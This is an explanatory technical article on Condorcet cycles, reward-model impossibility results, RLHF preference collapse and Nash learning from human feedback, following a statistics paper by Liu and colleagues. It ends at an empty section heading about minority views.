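# Condorcet Cycles and Nash Learning in Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences

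## What does the paper claim, and what must one know to follow it?

Developers train large language models to give answers that people like. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns people's comparisons of answers into one numerical score per answer. But people disagree, and the majority opinions of a group may not fit any set of scores. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) worked out how often this mismatch occurs under two random models of the people giving feedback. They also asked whether another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, serves people in the minority better.

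The smallest case has one prompt, three responses to it, and three equal groups of labelers, the people who compare a model's responses.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| B | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 1 |
| C | Response 3 | Response 1 | Response 2 |

Groups A and C put response 1 above response 2, so two thirds of the labelers prefer 1 to 2. Two thirds also prefer 2 to 3 (groups A and B) and 3 to 1 (groups B and C), so every response loses to another by two to one.

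No scores for the three responses can agree with all of these majorities. Response 1 would have to score higher than 2, and 2 higher than 3, so 1 would have to score higher than 3. But the majority for 3 over 1 requires the reverse. Each labeler's own ranking is consistent, and the contradiction arises only when their votes are combined.

A loop of this kind is called a Condorcet cycle. Majorities prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and so on, but they also prefer the last to the first. The cycle is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, whose 1785 book was partly about voting theory.

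### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the method into three stages. In the first, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. The result is a starting policy, π₀, which is a probability distribution over responses from which the model draws its answer to a prompt.

Next, labelers compare pairs of responses, because choosing the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In the survey's running example the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the labeler preferred that answer. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices: a function r that gives each response a single number, meant to be higher for responses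 people prefer. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeler prefers y to y′ is

P(y over y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))].

The probability that a labeler prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The labeler prefers the higher-scored response with probability 73 percent if the difference is 1 and 88 percent if it is 2, and equal scores mean an even chance. Fitting the model means choosing the r that makes the labelers' recorded choices most probable. In practice, r is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a number.

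The formula uses the same r for everyone. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out, this treats all labelers as if they shared the same underlying preferences, so a real difference of opinion looks the same as a careless mistake. Even trained labelers often disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 37 and 23 percent from two earlier RLHF projects.

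The three groups' preferences form a cycle. If labelers compare every pair equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are all equal. The reward model then predicts an even split for each pair, although the labelers actually split two to one.

In the last stage the developer trains the policy π to score highly without moving too far from where it began. For a given prompt the objective is to maximise

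(average of r(y) under π) − τ · KL(π, π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart, and the weight τ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. Developers add the penalty because a reward model is only an estimate, and a policy trained only to maximize the score can drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

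This problem has an exact solution, provided the model can represent any policy and the training finds the optimum:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute the formula back into the objective. For any policy π, the objective then equals τ log Z − τ · KL(π, π₁). The first part does not depend on π. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π₁, so π₁ is the best policy there is.

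What happens as τ shrinks can be read off from the odds between two responses a and b:

π₁(a)/π₁(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/τ).

If a has even a slightly higher score, the exponential grows without limit as τ goes to zero. In the limit, the trained model gives the top-scoring response to the prompt with probability one, as long as the starting policy gave that response nonzero probability. This concentration on a single response is called collapse.

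Xiao and colleagues give an example in which 51 percent of labelers prefer one response and 49 percent prefer the other. A reward model that fits this split perfectly gives the first response a slightly higher score, and with no penalty, the trained model never gives the second. They call this result almost trivial, since an average is highest when all the weight is on the highest value. But the example separates two complaints about RLHF that are easy to confuse, because the trained model ignores the preference of 49 percent of labelers even though there is no cycle and nothing is wrong with the reward model.

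How small τ must be before the policy almost always gives the same response depends on the gap in scores. Suppose the starting policy gives both responses equally often and labelers split 51 to 49 between them. The formula gives the same 51 to 49 split at τ = 1, 60 to 40 at τ = 0.1, and 98 to 2 at τ = 0.01. If the scores differ by 1, which corresponds to a 73 percent majority, the odds are already about 22,000 to one at τ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues study the limit in which τ goes to zero because, they say, developers usually keep it small. This limit is a fair approximation when the scores clearly differ, but a poor one for near-ties.

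The starting policy can also make the trained model all but ignore minority preferences, even when τ is not small. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. According to them, the trained model reproduces the labelers' split only when τ = 1 and π₀ is uniform over the responses, which no real language model is. When they drew random pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting policy very often gave one response nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is the cause, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words and falls quickly as the response gets longer. The University of Pennsylvania reports that the work appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Three of its authors, Xiao, Long and Su, later wrote the paper on Condorcet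 cycles.

Cycles and collapse can also occur together. If group A in the example has 34 percent of the labelers and B and C have 33 percent each, the cycle remains, but response 1 wins slightly more than half of its comparisons overall and gets the highest fitted score. As τ goes to zero, the model's probability of giving response 1 goes to one, although 66 percent of the labelers prefer response 3 to it. But the scores are so close that at τ = 0.1, a model that started with equal probabilities for the three responses would still give response 1 only 38 percent of the time.

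Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, has the same difficulty even though it leaves out the separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to write r as the logarithm of π₁(y)/π₀(y), then trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun note that it still relies on one score per response and on the Bradley–Terry formula.

### What Nash learning changes

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then trained toward a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy, which is an equilibrium of a game between two policies. They chose this approach partly because single scores cannot represent a cycle, and they illustrated this with three people whose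 rankings are those of groups A, B and C.

### The four claims

The results in the paper by Liu and colleagues depend on how they define a reward model that represents a group's preferences. Whenever more than half of the labelers prefer one response to another, the reward model must give the preferred response the higher score. The size of the majority does not matter, and the scores need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula or any other. Because the definition is so loose, a negative result under it also holds under any stricter one. But a single cycle among the responses counts as failure, even if it involves only responses that nobody would want the language model to give.

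With that definition, the claims are these:

1. A reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.
2. If at least three labelers rank the responses at random, a cycle is almost certain once there are many responses.
3. As the KL penalty vanishes, Nash learning yields a mixed strategy, a policy that gives positive probability to more than one response, if and only if there is no Condorcet winning response. Such a response is one that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time.
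4. If at least three labelers rank the responses at random, a Condorcet winning response is unlikely once there are many responses.

Claims 1 and 2 are the "impossibility" of the title, and claims 3 and 4 are the "possibility". Together, they support Nash learning: when there are many responses, reward models almost always misrepresent the group's preferences and RLHF tends to collapse to a single response, while Nash learning nearly always continues to produce several.

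Claims 1 and 3 are exact equivalences that hold wherever the preferences come from, as long as no two responses are tied. Claims 2 and 4 are about probabilities, and they apply to real feedback only to the extent that real labelers resemble the random ones in the theorems.

Liu and colleagues model random labelers in two ways. Under impartial culture, a standard assumption in voting theory, each labeler independently draws a ranking, with all possible rankings equally likely. The Luce model allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeler fills the ranking from the top down, picking each remaining response with probability proportional to its weight. When all the weights are equal, the Luce model reduces to impartial culture. The theorems require the weights to stay between two fixed positive bounds as the number of responses grows, so no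 response can become overwhelmingly better than the rest.

Liu and colleagues take "many responses" to mean that the number of responses, n, goes to infinity while the number of labelers, m, stays fixed. They chose this limit because a model can produce endlessly many different answers to one prompt, but only a few people will rank them. Research on elections, by contrast, usually has few candidates and lets the number of voters grow.

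### Publication history

The paper has changed a good deal since the preprint of March 2025, in which Liu and colleagues proved the two probability results only for impartial culture. They also proposed a training algorithm, Nash Rejection Sampling, for finding the equilibrium with less computation than the method of Munos and colleagues, and tried it on a small Llama model.

Liu and colleagues posted a revised version in April 2026, and the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted the paper. The revision extends both probability results to the Luce model and omits the algorithm and its experiment, leaving theorems and simulations. In the first version's introduction, they compared their result on Condorcet winning responses with a bound from 1971. In the revised introduction, they acknowledge that Sauermann found the exact rate in 2022 for impartial culture and an odd number of labelers, and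 they present the extension beyond equally likely rankings as their new contribution. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* was also a poster at ICML 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences, and its abstract includes the Luce model.

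## When can no reward model represent a group's preferences, and how likely is that?

Liu and colleagues say a reward model captures a group's preferences if its scores rank every pair of responses as the majority does. If majorities prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, the scores 3, 2 and 1 capture those preferences, and so do 100, 0.5 and 0.4.

### Why a cycle is the only obstacle

One response beats another if a majority prefers it. As with the cycle of three, a cycle of any length rules out a reward model, because the scores would have to fall at every step and yet end where they began. Conversely, a suitable reward model exists whenever there is no cycle (Theorem 2.1 of the paper).

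To see why, start from any response and move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Since there are finitely many responses, the walk must either stop or revisit a response. Revisiting one would complete a cycle, so without cycles the walk stops at a response that no other beats. Give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat the search among the rest, giving each new pick a lower score than the last. If y beats y′, the search cannot pick y′ while y remains, so y gets the higher score. Liu and colleagues get the same order with a slightly different argument and assume that no pair is tied, but the argument here also works with ties.

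Without ties, any cycle contains a cycle of three (Proposition 2.7). Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three responses, in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and so on up to yᵣ, which beats y₁. If yᵣ beats y₂, then y₂ to yᵣ form a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction. So y₂ beats yᵣ, and y₁, y₂ and yᵣ form a cycle of three. For 100 responses, checking all 161,700 triples is therefore enough to determine whether there is a cycle.

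Here the assumption about ties does matter. Suppose four labelers rank four responses 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. Majorities of three to one prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1, but 1 ties with 3 and 2 ties with 4, so no three responses form a cycle. Four labelers can never produce a cycle of three. Each of the cycle's three majorities would need at least three votes, or nine in total, but a labeler with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the majorities, so four labelers can supply at most eight votes.

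*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies a related result, Arrow's impossibility theorem, to RLHF. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair without regard to other options, and avoid making one person a dictator. Theorem 2.1 concerns only one rule, majority vote on each pair, and identifies the groups for which that rule yields a consistent ranking. If a group has no cycle, majority vote gives it a consistent ranking despite Arrow's theorem.

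### Getting the order right and getting the percentages right

In the Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF, scores must put responses in the right order, and the difference between two scores must also equal the log-odds of the preference, log[P/(1 − P)], where P is the share of labelers who prefer the first response. Around any loop of responses, the score differences cancel, so the log-odds must add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call this total the cycle sum. If each response in a loop of three beats the next by a two-thirds majority, each log-odds is log 2, and the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, rather than zero.

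The condition is also sufficient. Xing (2026) proved in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop and no comparison is unanimous, exact Bradley–Terry scores exist and are unique up to an added constant.

A group can fail this test without having a Condorcet cycle. Suppose 60 percent of labelers prefer response 1 to 2, 60 percent prefer 2 to 3, and 60 percent prefer 1 to 3. Scores that rank 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 match every majority preference. But to fit the first two percentages exactly, the score must drop by log 1.5 from 1 to 2 and again from 2 to 3. The total drop is log 2.25, so an exact fit would need 69 percent of labelers to prefer 1 to 3.

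The mismatch can even give the wrong response the highest score. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labelers rank three responses 1-2-3 and the other three rank them 3-1-2. There is no cycle, because response 3 beats both of the others. But response 1 wins 100 percent of its comparisons with response 2 and 40 percent of those with response 3, for an average of 70 percent, while response 3 averages 60 percent. If labelers compare every pair equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry model therefore gives response 1 the highest score. A reward model that captures this group's preferences exists, but the standard fitting procedure does not find it. So the absence of cycles does not guarantee that RLHF will follow the majority's preferences.

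Such errors can occur even when people agree about what is good. Xing considers labelers who share the same values but notice some differences more easily than others, as when one answer contains a subtle factual mistake and another is obviously rude. A hidden flaw splits the labelers nearly 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry model treats that split as a small difference in quality. In one of his examples, with three responses, the majority favors the better response in every pair, but the fitted scores still rank one response above a better one.

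The cycle sum also measures how badly a reward model must fit, which Theorem 2.1 does not address. Dong and colleagues prove that a weighted average of squared cycle sums sets a lower limit on the extra prediction loss of any reward model whose predictions are no more lopsided than the actual splits. They also point out that a reward model can only give different scores to responses that its internal features distinguish. If those features do not distinguish responses 1 and 3 in the three-group cycle, the model gives both the same score, which hides the contradiction but makes the model predict an even split where labelers divide two to one. Richer features remove that error but expose more comparisons that no set of scores can fit.

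### How often random labelers produce a cycle

Theorem 2.2 concerns impartial culture, under which all rankings are equally likely. The case of three labelers can be worked out by hand.

In one possible cycle among three responses, majorities of the three labelers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Each majority needs at least two votes, so the cycle needs at least six. A labeler's ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps, so each labeler must agree with exactly two, and no two can reject the same step. The only rankings that do this are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, one per labeler. There are six ways to assign them to the labelers, and another six for the cycle in the opposite direction. Each labeler has six possible rankings, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations, so the chance of a cycle in the triple is 12/216, or 1/18.

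Next, divide the responses into separate triples. A labeler can draw a random ranking by giving every response an independent random number and sorting the numbers. The order within one triple depends only on that triple's three numbers, so separate triples are independent. Among n responses there are ⌊n/3⌋ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the chance that none is cyclic is 17/18 multiplied by itself that many times. Hence

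chance of a cycle ≥ 1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋.

| Responses | Separate triples | Chance of a cycle, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 16 percent |
| 30 | 10 | 44 percent |
| 100 | 33 | 85 percent |
| 300 | 100 | 99.7 percent |

These figures are lower bounds, and they are probably well below the true chance when there are few responses. Nine responses contain 84 triples, but the argument uses only three of them. On average, about 4.7 of these triples (84/18) are cyclic.

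Under impartial culture, the result also holds for larger panels. Four labelers cannot produce a cycle of three responses, so Liu and colleagues use groups of four. The chance that a group forms a four-cycle is at least 1 in 2,304, so the proven lower bound on the chance of a cycle reaches one half only at about 6,400 responses. For five or more labelers, they show that the chance that a given triple forms a cycle is always at least some fixed positive number. As the number of labelers grows, this chance approaches about 8.8 percent, which follows from the covariances in their proof.

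Equal chances for all rankings would mean that no response is better than any other, which is hard to believe of real answers to a prompt. Theorem 2.3 therefore uses the Luce model, in which labelers fill their rankings from the top in proportion to each response's weight, λᵢ. For three responses,

P(1-2-3) = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) × λ₂/(λ₂ + λ₃).

Liu and colleagues warn against confusing this model with the Plackett–Luce model, but the 2026 review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* uses "Plackett–Luce" for exactly this way of building a ranking.

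The proof of Theorem 2.3 follows the same plan. We can assume that each labeler starts a random clock for every response, with an exponentially distributed waiting time of rate λᵢ, and ranks the responses in the order their clocks ring. This produces exactly the Luce probabilities, and separate triples are again independent because they use separate clocks.

If all weights lie between A and B, the first factor in the formula above is at least A/(3B) and the second at least A/(2B). Any particular ranking of three responses therefore has probability at least A²/(6B²). For three labelers, or for five or more, some assignment of rankings to labelers produces a cycle, and the chance that m labelers draw exactly that assignment is at least (A²/6B²)^m. The resulting bound is

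chance of a cycle ≥ 1 − exp[−(A²/6B²)^m · (n − 2)/3].

Four labelers again need groups of four responses and a smaller constant.

The bound approaches one exponentially as n grows, but the constant multiplying n can be very small. With three labelers and weights that differ by at most a factor of two, (A²/6B²)^m is 1/13,824, and the bound reaches one half only at about 29,000 responses. Each additional labeler divides the constant by 24, so with five labelers the bound reaches one half only at more than 16 million responses.

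For three labelers, most of that weakness comes from the proof. It counts one assignment of rankings and assumes the lowest possible probability for each. Adding up all twelve assignments gives the exact chance that a triple with weights a, b and c is cyclic:

12(abc)² / [(a + b + c)³ (a + b)(b + c)(c + a)].

With equal weights this is 1/18, as before. If the weights are within a factor of two of each other, it is at least 1/24, which is enough to make a cycle more likely than not among 51 responses. If the weights can differ by a factor of ten, the same argument requires about 730 responses. So for panels of three, cycles are common with far fewer responses than Theorem 2.3 requires to guarantee one.

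### A small panel and the population behind it

The same formulas raise a difficulty for the paper's conclusion about reward models. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen labeler prefers response i to response j with probability

λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ),

which is the chance that i's clock rings before j's. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) includes a proof of this standard fact. Setting r = log λ turns the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, with no error at all. The population from which Theorem 2.3 draws its labelers therefore has a perfect reward model, even by the strict standard under which every cycle sum must be zero. Under impartial culture all the weights are equal and every pair is tied in the population, so a constant score fits exactly.

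In both models, the cycles come from the finite panel. Even if a population's majority preferences are consistent, those of three people drawn at random from it may form a cycle, just as three people drawn from a country that leans one way may vote the other way. With enough triples, at least one cycle is almost certain.

If the number of responses stays fixed and their weights are all different, these accidental cycles disappear as the panel grows. By the law of large numbers, the share of the panel that prefers i to j approaches λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is not one half, so every panel majority eventually agrees with the population majority. With three responses of weights 4, 2 and 1, the chance of a cycle is 2.5 percent for three labelers. For 101 labelers it is below 0.4 percent, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average differs from its expected value.

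Impartial culture is the exception because it makes each labeler equally likely to prefer either of two responses, so chance decides every majority however many people vote. The margins still shrink as the number of labelers grows. With 10,001 labelers, the share preferring one response to another typically differs from one half by about half a percentage point, so a reward model that scores the two equally misses only a very small majority.

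Political scientists have long known that the chance of a cycle depends heavily on those ties. *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List, 2001) showed that, for three options, arbitrarily small systematic departures from impartial culture can make this chance approach zero as the number of voters increases. List called impartial culture "a rather unstable limiting case". A Luce model with three different weights is one such departure.

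How quickly accidental cycles vanish as the panel grows depends on how close together the weights are. If 100 responses have weights from 1 to 2, each larger than the last by the same ratio, neighboring weights differ by only 0.7 percent. The panel would then need close to a million labelers for a 95 percent chance that its majorities match the population's on all 4,950 pairs. In Theorem 2.3, the number of responses grows while the weights stay within fixed bounds, so the weights get closer together. The panel does not grow, so the theorem does not conflict with the law of large numbers.

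In the theorem, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, but Dong and colleagues describe this as happening "as the annotator pool grows". With a fixed set of unequal Luce responses, a cycle becomes less likely as the number of annotators grows.

This difficulty does not arise if the panel is itself the group the model will serve. If three colleagues commission a model for their own use, no larger population's preferences would correct theirs, so a cycle among the three is a real conflict. Mishra argues that developers should build models for specific groups of users, since no democratic procedure can respect everyone's private preferences at once. Some of those groups could be small. But developers of general-purpose models usually hire labelers to represent a much larger public, so a cycle that would vanish with more labelers is a measurement error.

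Second, real populations need not resemble the Luce model. They may consist of blocs, like the three groups in the opening example, and the blocs need not be equal in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a population with three types of annotator whose rankings follow the same rotating pattern. Majorities form a cycle as long as each type is less than half of the population, because only one type opposes each step. Mishra's illustration of voting rules has this structure, with blocs of 30, 45 and 25 percent, although he uses it for another purpose. The majorities around its cycle are 55, 75 and 70 percent, so they are not near-ties.

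More labelers make such a cycle easier to detect. Three people drawn at random from three equal blocs reveal it only if each comes from a different bloc, which happens 22 percent of the time. As the panel grows, the chance of detecting the cycle approaches one. List proved the same result for departures from impartial culture that follow Condorcet's pattern, but thought these were probably less common in real electorates than other departures.

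Liu and colleagues described a population by the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses. When they drew those shares at random, about 6 percent of the populations had a cycle. Adding labelers would not remove these cycles, because the shares describe the whole population. But the calculation covers only three responses and treats all divisions of opinion as equally plausible. The theorems showing that cycles are almost certain apply to panels drawn from impartial culture or the Luce model, and neither contains blocs.

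## When does Nash learning give varied answers, and does that protect minority views?

Nash learning assigns no scores, so a cycle does not stop it. For two policies π and π′, let P(π over π′) be the chance that a randomly chosen labeler prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The method's target is the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′).

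### When a single response takes everything

Any policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above one half. At an equilibrium, π and π′ are best replies to each other. Since π is a best reply to π′, it wins at least as often against π′ as a copy of π′ would, which is half the time. Since π′ is a best reply to π, no other opponent gives π a lower win rate, so π wins at least half the time against every policy.

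Theorem 3.1 of Liu and colleagues follows quickly. Suppose no two responses tie. If always giving response y is part of an equilibrium, y wins at least half the time against every other response. Without ties, this means a majority prefers y to each of them, so y is a Condorcet winning response. Conversely, if y is a Condorcet winning response, the policy that always gives y wins at least half the time against any policy, so it is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to y more than half the time.

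Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, so without a Condorcet winning response, every equilibrium is a mixed strategy. Each one must include at least three responses, because if it had only two, the one that beats the other would do better alone.

Nash learning can settle on a single response, rather than a mixture, even when some of the responses form a cycle. Each entry in the table for Example 3.2 of the paper is the percentage of labelers who prefer the row's response to the column's.

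| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 50 | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| Response 2 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 48 |
| Response 3 | 54 | 49 | 50 | 49 |
| Response 4 | 53 | 52 | 51 | 50 |

Responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, so no reward model can represent these preferences. But response 4 narrowly beats all three, and Nash learning gives it every time.

### How a cycle divides the probability

Suppose 51 percent of labelers prefer response 1 to 2, 60 percent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 percent prefer 3 to 1. The equilibrium gives the responses probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all positive, and each response must win exactly half the time against this mixture. For response 1, the advantage over 2 has to cancel the disadvantage against 3, so 0.01 p₂ = 0.20 p₃. For response 2, 0.10 p₃ = 0.01 p₁. Hence

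p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = 0.10 : 0.20 : 0.01,

or about 32, 65 and 3 percent.

Each response's share depends on the margin between the other two. Response 3 gets 3 percent because responses 1 and 2 are nearly tied, even though it has the highest average win rate (55 percent). Response 1 gets ten times as much despite having the lowest (40.5 percent). Since a large majority prefers response 3 to response 1, an opponent could use response 3 to beat response 1, and the defense is to give response 2 often.

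When the margins are similar, the responses get similar shares. Nash learning has the most to offer in cases like the earlier example with groups of 34, 33 and 33 percent, where RLHF collapses to response 1 but the Nash equilibrium gives the three responses 34, 32 and 34 percent.

### How often is there a Condorcet winning response?

Liu and colleagues prove that when m labelers rank n responses at random, the probability that a Condorcet winning response exists is of order n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The result holds for impartial culture and any Luce model with bounded weights.

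| Labelers | The chance falls like |
|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−1/2) |
| 4 | n^(−1) |
| 5 | n^(−2/3) |

For larger odd panels the exponent approaches −1, and for even panels it is always −1.

Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968, from numerical evidence, that the chance of a Condorcet winner goes to zero as the number of alternatives, n, grows. May proved this in 1971, with a bound of order n^(−1/2) for every fixed number of voters from three up. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) credits May with the exact order for three voters. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) gives the exact rate for larger odd numbers of voters. Sauermann's argument relies on all rankings being equally likely, so Liu and colleagues needed a different one for the Luce model.

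A rough count explains the exponent. Take a response y, let uⱼ be the fraction of the other responses that labeler j ranks above it, and write l for ⌈m/2⌉. Then y is a Condorcet winning response only if no set of l labelers all prefer the same rival to it. A given set of l labelers all prefer a given rival with probability roughly equal to the product of their uⱼ, so the expected number of such rivals is about n times that product. Keeping this number below one for every set requires each uⱼ to be around n^(−1/l) or less. Under impartial culture, uⱼ is close to uniform between 0 and 1, so all m labelers rank y that high with probability around n^(−m/l). Any of the n responses could be the winning one, which multiplies the probability by n and gives n^(1−m/l). Bounded weights change each labeler's chance of ranking y that high by at most a constant factor, so the rate stays the same.

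For three labelers under impartial culture, this calculation gives a leading term of 2.78/√n for the probability that a Condorcet winning response exists among n responses. The probability is about 26 percent for 100 responses, 9 percent for 1,000 and 3 percent for 10,000. Three labelers who rank 100 responses produce a cycle at least 85 percent of the time, so at least one in ten such panels has both a cycle and a Condorcet winning response, as in Example 3.2.

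The explicit bound in Theorem 3.2 is far weaker than these figures. With three labelers and equal weights, it exceeds one, and so rules nothing out, until n reaches about 10³⁰. Theorem 3.3 gives a matching lower bound, so the exponent cannot be improved.

Liu and colleagues also checked the rate by simulation, running each setting a million times with three to six labelers and 100 to 400 responses. All responses had equal weight except the first, whose weight ranged from 1 to about 1.65 times the others'. They estimated the chance that the first response wins, which should fall like n^(−m/l), a factor of n faster than the chance that any response wins. The estimates closely matched this prediction.

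Panels with an even number of labelers need one more step, because they can tie. If a response beats some others and ties with the rest, always giving it is an equilibrium, although it is not a Condorcet winning response. For four labelers, the lemmas behind Theorem 3.2 imply that the chance of such a response falls at least as fast as n^(−1/3), again up to logarithms. This bound goes to zero much more slowly than the n^(−1) in the table.

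The result still holds if a few labelers do not follow the Luce model. Corollary 3.8 allows them to have any rankings, as long as more than ⌈m/2⌉ of the m labelers follow the model. In a panel of five, this allows one such labeler.

Whether a Condorcet winner exists depends heavily on what most labelers are like. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) calls impartial culture, which assumes that every ranking is equally likely, highly unrealistic and cites an argument that it makes Condorcet winners look much rarer than they are. In a spatial model common in political science, voters and alternatives have positions and voters prefer the alternatives closest to them. With 15 voters, this model produced a Condorcet winner in 98 percent of cases with three alternatives and 59 percent with 50. But Sauermann showed that some distributions of rankings make Condorcet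 winners even rarer than impartial culture does.

Bounded weights also poorly describe a prompt with one correct answer. One response may be overwhelmingly better than the rest, and a developer would want the model to collapse to it. Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with prompts that ask for opinions.

### How the two methods compare

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a majority prefers the highest-reward response to every other response. This makes it the Condorcet winning response, and both methods collapse to it (Theorem 3.4).

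This limits the probability result, because a Luce population has exact Bradley–Terry preferences. If a developer trained an accurate preference model of a whole Luce population with one best response, Nash learning would always give that response, just as RLHF does. The mixed strategies in Liu and colleagues' theorem appear only when the preference model reproduces the majorities among the few people sampled for the panel.

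The methods can also collapse to different responses. In the earlier example of five labelers, two with the ranking 1-2-3 and three with 3-1-2, RLHF picks response 1 and Nash learning picks response 3. RLHF picks response 1 because it wins the Borda count, a voting rule in which each labeler gives a response one point for every response ranked below it. Response 1 gets 7 points, response 3 gets 6 and response 2 gets 2. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that fitted Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses in the order of their Borda scores, so unregularised RLHF always picks the Borda winner.

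*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five rankings, with colors in place of responses, to argue for Nash learning. Removing response 2 makes RLHF switch from response 1 to response 3, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. Nash learning gives response 3 with or without response 2.

More broadly, they argue that Nash learning implements an old voting rule called maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average when voters compare one draw from each. Kreweras described the rule in the 1960s, and Fishburn studied it in the 1980s. If no labelers are indifferent, or if indifferent labelers choose at random, the solution to the Nash objective is exactly a maximal lottery. This solution is unique except in special cases with ties, according to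 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

The rule suits language models in several ways. It needs only pairwise comparisons, the kind of data developers collect. It picks the Condorcet winning response when there is one. Adding near-copies of a response ("clones") does not change the probabilities of the others, which matters when a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem that it is the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. Brandl and colleagues add that the draws are fair in advance to the people affected, however often they are repeated. Their example is software that chooses songs for a group of listeners. A language model that answers the same question many times is in a similar position.

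Maximal lotteries also have the defect that a response can lose probability by rising in people's rankings, which means they lack the property Kim and colleagues call monotonicity. In the three-cycle above, if the majority for response 3 over response 1 grows from 70 to 80 percent and nothing else changes, response 3's probability falls from 3.2 to 2.4 percent.

All these comparisons assume that τ goes to zero. With a KL penalty for both players, the game has a single equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of players who choose better options more often but not always. Each player then faces the RLHF problem with r(y) replaced by the chance that y beats the opponent, so the earlier closed-form solution gives

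π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(P(y over π)/τ) / Z.

In the three-cycle with majorities of 51, 60 and 70 percent, a model that started with equal probabilities would give responses 1, 2 and 3 about 20, 48 and 32 percent at τ = 0.1. Response 3 keeps nearly a third even though its share almost vanishes as τ approaches 0.

The same τ has different effects in RLHF and Nash learning. Suppose preferences between two responses split 51 to 49, and the starting model gives both equal probability. With τ = 0.01, RLHF gives 98 to 2 and Nash learning gives 73 to 27. The extra diversity is mostly due to units, because RLHF works with log-odds and Nash learning with probabilities. Near an even split, a difference in log-odds is about four times as large as the corresponding difference in probability. Nash learning also gives 98 to 2 if τ is cut to a quarter of that value.

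Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training before it converges, so RLHF models collapse only partly. Even in the limit, RLHF need not collapse if the fitted scores are exactly equal. This happens in the cycle of three equal groups, where RLHF leaves the starting policy unchanged. But small errors in the scores make them unequal. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small model on such a cycle, RLHF settled on one arbitrary color while their Nash-type method gave each color about a third of the time.

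### What happens to minority views

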